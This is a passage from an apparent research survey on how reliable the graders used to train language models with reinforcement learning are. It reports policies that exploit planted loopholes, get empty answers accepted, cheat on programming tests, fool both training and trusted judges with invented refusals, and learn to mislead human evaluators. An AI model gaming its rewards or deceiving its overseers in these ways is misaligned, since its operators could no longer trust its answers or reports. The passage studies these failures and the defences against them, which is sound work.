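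Controls can also test the policy. Roth and colleagues planted loopholes in games so that a program could record every use of them. When models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to find the loophole, and then almost always used it again. An audit of first attempts alone would miss much of this behavior. But planted loopholes and stock answers reveal only known weaknesses, so auditors still need to check a sample of the policy's real answers.

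### Why accuracy on a fixed test is a weak guide

Designers often choose a grader by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains two such sets for graders that see a reference answer. At least two people labelled each item. The ordinary set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The hard set has 1,000 answers on which five strong language models had split three to two.

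| Grader | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row follows from the mix of answers, since 709 of the 1,000 answers in the hard set are wrong. Rejecting every answer would score 70.9%, so GPT-4o's 72.6% is barely better. The hard set is also especially unfavourable to Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, because they were among the five models whose disagreements determined which answers it contains.

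A grader's accuracy partly predicts how well training with it will go. Yan and colleagues trained a small policy with five graders, whose scores on the ordinary set ranged from 61% to 95%. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that scored 92% or more improved the policy, while those at 81% or below made it worse. But a high score doesn't show that a grader will reject empty answers, as the collapsed training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge demonstrated. The much less accurate xVerify-0.5B-I almost never accepted an empty answer.

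A fixed set also can't show how a grader will handle a better policy. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

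Weaker models tend to contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or give no final answer, all of which a judge can notice. Stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to notice, even for judges that reasoned at length. Using a stronger judge gave little extra protection against the strongest models' errors, and results were similar whether Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4o filtered the answers.

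This study compared different models rather than tracking one policy as it improved, and its judges had no reference answers. On the ordinary VerifyBench set, removing reference answers lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%. It is plausible that a judge with references also gets worse as a policy improves, but Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence either way. Measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training would provide such evidence.

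### Which defences researchers have tested

The table condenses the comparison of defences in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, which covers work published up to September 2026.

| Defence | Errors in the tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random errors, rejections that depend on format | Fails on wrong references that match the policy's own mistakes |
| Stronger or additional graders | Correct answers that rules reject, exploited judges | Studies rarely report the new grader's false positives |
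| Training judges to resist deception | Empty answers, strings from searches | One policy and judge, or no training run |
| Structural checks, such as renaming | Listing labels, exploited step graders | Each check suits only certain tasks |
| Auditing data and tests | Wrong references, thin tests, examples that contain cheating | Covers only what someone audits |
| Securing the test environment | Agents that exploit the grading software | Mostly tests of finished models |
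| Occasional use of a trusted check | Plateaus and collapse | The policy keeps writing the trigger |
| Detecting exploitation | The start of exploitation, rewritten tests | Usually detects exploitation without stopping it |
| Combining judges | Correlated judges, stock answers | No tests in reinforcement learning |

Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. Six are the experiments by Egashira, Huang, Helff, Agrawal, Khalifa, Li and their colleagues described earlier. In the seventh, Wu and Tang found a pattern in the policy's internal activity that accompanied cheating, and they lowered the reward when it appeared. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers, but the policy still solved only 12% of the programming problems. The targeted audits of Li, Wang and colleagues are another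 test, but they appeared too late for the survey. Zhou partly filled the last gap in the table by training a policy against a panel, though with a simpler method than reinforcement learning.

Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

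Gupta and Joshi therefore propose a reporting protocol. Researchers would report the grader's exact version and settings, and its false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They would test model-based graders with deceptive answers and report a trusted score beside the training reward. They would give results for the best and final versions of the policy, since the best version alone can hide a late collapse. The protocol also includes repeated runs, more than one model family, a comparison with random rewards, and test questions newer than the model.

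### When the trusted check is fooled too

An audit fails if the policy's answers fool both the training grader and the trusted one, because both scores then rise together. In one case, a policy's invented refusals received high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well as from the judge it trained against. Using several strong models as the trusted check makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used would be worth only about 1.6 independent votes if its errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's panel on RewardBench.

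A trusted check is most useful when it works differently from the grader used in training. If a language model supplies the reward, an exact match with a hidden answer or a fresh set of tests is a better audit than another language model. The check should also be kept out of training. Even choosing the version of the policy with the best audit score mildly optimises against the audit, so a final evaluation should use a check that played no part in that choice.

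For tasks without an exact check, people can read some of the answers. They can notice problems that no one thought to put in a rubric, and their errors may be less alike than those of models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine-model panel. But Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. A reviewer who only reads an answer judges how convincing it is, much as a language model does. Reviewers are harder to mislead if they have time to run the code, look up the sources or work out the answer before they see the policy's version.

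Delayed outcomes, such as whether a repaired program fails again or a proposed compound can be made, provide evidence that persuasive writing can't change. Ding and colleagues report that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Physical experiments are a stronger check, but someone still has to interpret them. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Outcomes tend to arrive too late to guide a training run, but developers can compare them with the trusted check's earlier verdicts to find which kinds of answer it gets wrong.
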